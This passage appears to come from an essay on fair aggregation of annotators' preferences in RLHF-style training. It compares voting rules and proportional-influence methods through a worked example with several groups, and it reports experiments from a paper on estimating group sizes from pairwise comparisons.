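| Most popular outcome | Yes | Yes | No | No |
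| Leximin | Yes | Only if people can be excluded from outcomes they claim to dislike | Yes | No |
| Highest product of satisfactions | Yes | No, even with exclusion | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional utilitarian | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer who expects annotators to answer honestly has good reason to prefer the product rule. Its result can't be changed to make one group better off without making another worse off, and it gives groups stronger guarantees than the conditional utilitarian rule does. The conditional utilitarian rule makes more sense when many people have a stake in the result and know how the rule works.

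### Proportional influence for A, B and C

Groups A and B, together 95% of the population, like style x best, and C likes z best. Each group's influence matches its size, so if people put their shares on their favourites, the policy uses x 95% of the time and z 5%. A then gets 8.7, B gets 6.8 and C gets 1.1, and the population average is 7.85.

The result doesn't depend on reward levels. The policy stays the same if a developer adds 7 to all of C's fitted rewards, or if A subtracts 8 from its ratings. C also can't gain more influence by becoming harder to please. A and B lose 52 units of reward for each unit C gains, as they do under maximin, but their total loss is a twentieth as large.

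This is also somewhat wasteful, because using x 90% of the time and y 10% of the time would raise B from 6.8 to 6.9 while leaving A at 8.7 and C at 1.1. Dividing time in proportion to people's first choices leaves out compromises like y, which is nobody's first choice.

This matters much more for D, the neglected group. Style v would suit D very well, and would suit A and B almost as well as x does. Because A and B still slightly prefer x, v gets only 5% if everyone backs a single favourite, and D's reward is 1.4. The conditional utilitarian rule would use v every time if A and B said they liked both styles, but they have no reason to say so, since naming only x gets them more of what they like best. The proof that the rule is strategyproof doesn't cover these slight preferences, because it assumes that people either like an outcome or don't.

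Defenders of maximin will say that 1.1 is far too little for C as well. C gains only 0.1 of a possible 2, and still gets its worst style in 19 responses out of 20. If C's members need plain wording because of a disability, one readable answer in 20 is almost useless to them. Smaller groups get even less, so a group of one person in a thousand gets one response in a thousand. Proportionality ensures that a minority has some influence, but someone who thinks the worst off have the strongest claims wants more for them than influence.

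Dworkin could reply that C's members have their fair share if they merely like z, and that insurance should deal with disability. This is reasonable for enthusiasts of ornate prose. It is less convincing when z demeans B, because C's 5% share would then be used to humiliate people. A developer would have to prohibit that use before dividing up the influence.

C could do better if its members could choose where to use their influence, as castaways choose what to buy. Suppose that 100 users each get 100 points to spend on different kinds of prompt, and that each style's share of the responses to a kind of prompt equals its share of the points spent there. Suppose also that 5% of prompts are about medicine. A and B spread their 9,500 points evenly across all prompts, so they spend 475 on medicine. C spends all 500 of its points on medicine. The model then uses z for 51% of medical answers and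 never uses it elsewhere. If A and B cared twice as much about medical answers and spent 950 points on them, C's share would fall to 34%.

This is close to Dworkin's auction, because what C has to give up depends on what others want. But it is easier to exploit than the auction. Members of A all benefit when any one of them spends points on x, so each would be tempted to leave the spending to the others. Dworkin's castaways don't have this temptation, because they don't share what they buy, such as Louis's claret.

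### Estimating group sizes from pooled comparisons

To give groups proportional influence, a developer has to know how large they are. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* shows how to estimate their sizes from anonymous comparisons without group labels. It groups people by their first choice, so A and B form a single group of 95%.

People whose first choice is response $y_i$ prefer it to every alternative. Their share of the population, $w_i$, therefore can't be larger than the share of people who prefer $y_i$ to its toughest rival:

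$$w_i \;\le\; u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j)$$

The method uses each response in proportion to this upper bound:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the three-group example, 95% of people prefer x to either alternative, so its bound is 0.95. Only 5% prefer y to x, and 5% prefer z to x, so y and z each have a bound of 0.05. The bounds add up to 1.05, and the policy uses x 90.5% of the time and y and z 4.8% each. C gets 1.14, slightly more than under exact proportionality.

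Style y gets a share even though it is nobody's first choice, because the comparisons don't rule out that some people like it best. The results would be the same if 90% of people ranked the styles x, y, z, 5% ranked them y, x, z, and 5% ranked them z, x, y. The method therefore can't guarantee exact proportionality, but each group's favourite gets at least a fraction $1/\sum_j u_j$ of the group's population share, and that fraction is 95% here.

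With $M$ possible responses, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share. This is a serious limit for a language model, which can write an enormous number of responses, unless the developer first sorts them into a few types. The theory also assumes that people answer according to a fixed ranking. If they choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, y's share in the example rises to 13%, mostly because members of B often pick y over x.

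The method is not strategyproof, but it limits how much of the policy a group can win for its favourite by lying. That response's probability can never exceed

$$\frac{u_k}{u_k + 1 - w_k} \;\le\; \frac{1 + w_k}{2}$$

For C the first expression is 5%, so lying could raise the use of z from 4.8% to at most 5%. C could do this by claiming to prefer x to y, but the policy would then stop using y and C's true reward would fall to 1.1. The protection against lying is weaker when a group's favourite is also popular with others. If a group of 5% has a favourite that nearly everyone prefers to any given rival, the limit is about 50%.

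The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. For one training set, they asked 1,000 simulated people to pick their favourite of ten colours. For the others, GPT-4.1 judged responses to ordinary prompts on behalf of groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. The win rate in the table is the percentage of comparisons the trained policy won against random choice for the films and against the original model for the rest. The lowest share is the smallest fraction that any group's favourite received of its proportional share. A value of 1 would be exact proportionality. The standard method was RLHF for the films and DPO for the language model.

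| Test | Win rate, proportional | Lowest share, proportional | Win rate, standard | Lowest share, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.9 | 0.49 | 77.8 | 0 |
| Colours | 61.6 | 0.09 | 85.7 | 0 |
| Expertise | 76.1 | 0.14 | 77.0 | 0.13 |
| Style | 84.0 | 0.50 | 84.8 | 0.38 |

The film results are the most encouraging, because even the worst-represented group got about half of its share, compared with nothing under RLHF. The language model did equally well on style, though DPO wasn't far behind. It was much less proportional on colours, where one group got only 9% of its share, and on expertise, where the method hardly differed from DPO. GPT-4.1 had to sort the responses by group in the last two tests, which added noise. These results fit An and Du's description of proportionality in trained systems as fragile.

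The lower win rates are partly expected from a proportional method, because win rates measure how often people prefer the policy's responses and so favour the majority. The researchers prove that no method can both guarantee every group some fraction of its share and always choose a response that beats every other by majority vote. Their method has a setting, $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the RLHF penalty), that shifts probability towards widely preferred responses. With $\beta = 1$ in the film test, a group that lied raised its favourite's probability by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 6.1 points under RLHF.

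### Separate policies for separate groups

Much of the conflict between A, B and C disappears if the developer trains two policies, one that uses x for A and B and one that uses z for C. Every group then reaches its ceiling, and the population average rises to 8.2, higher than any shared policy can achieve. C still gets only 3, but no other group gets less as a result. Members of C who exaggerate their dissatisfaction gain nothing, because they can already have the style they want.

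The envy test also becomes useful again, because people now receive different models. If C's model makes more factual mistakes because the developer trained it on less data, C's members may prefer the model that A and B use, even though they dislike its style. The developer would then have reason to spend more on C's model, regardless of C's reward. Deciding how much more means dividing computing time and money for annotators' wages, which are resources like those Dworkin had in mind.

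Separate policies also have drawbacks, because small groups supply little data and someone has to find out which policy suits each user. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* notes that methods for reflecting diverse views, including models that users can steer, generally assume that the developer knows who belongs to which group. When groups differ over style, such as ornate prose or plain wording, the simplest solution is to let users choose, which removes most of the reason to give either group control of a shared model.

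Giving each group its own model doesn't work when a response affects people other than the user. If C's members want help writing abuse about B, giving them their own model makes it easier for them to harm B. Harmless tastes can conflict as well. If a town uses a model to write its public notices, residents who can't follow the chosen style will miss the information. The town could issue each notice in two versions, or divide the notices between styles in proportion to the number of readers. But an employer who uses a model to screen job applicants can't let each applicant choose the policy used to judge them, or give each a proportional share of a single job.
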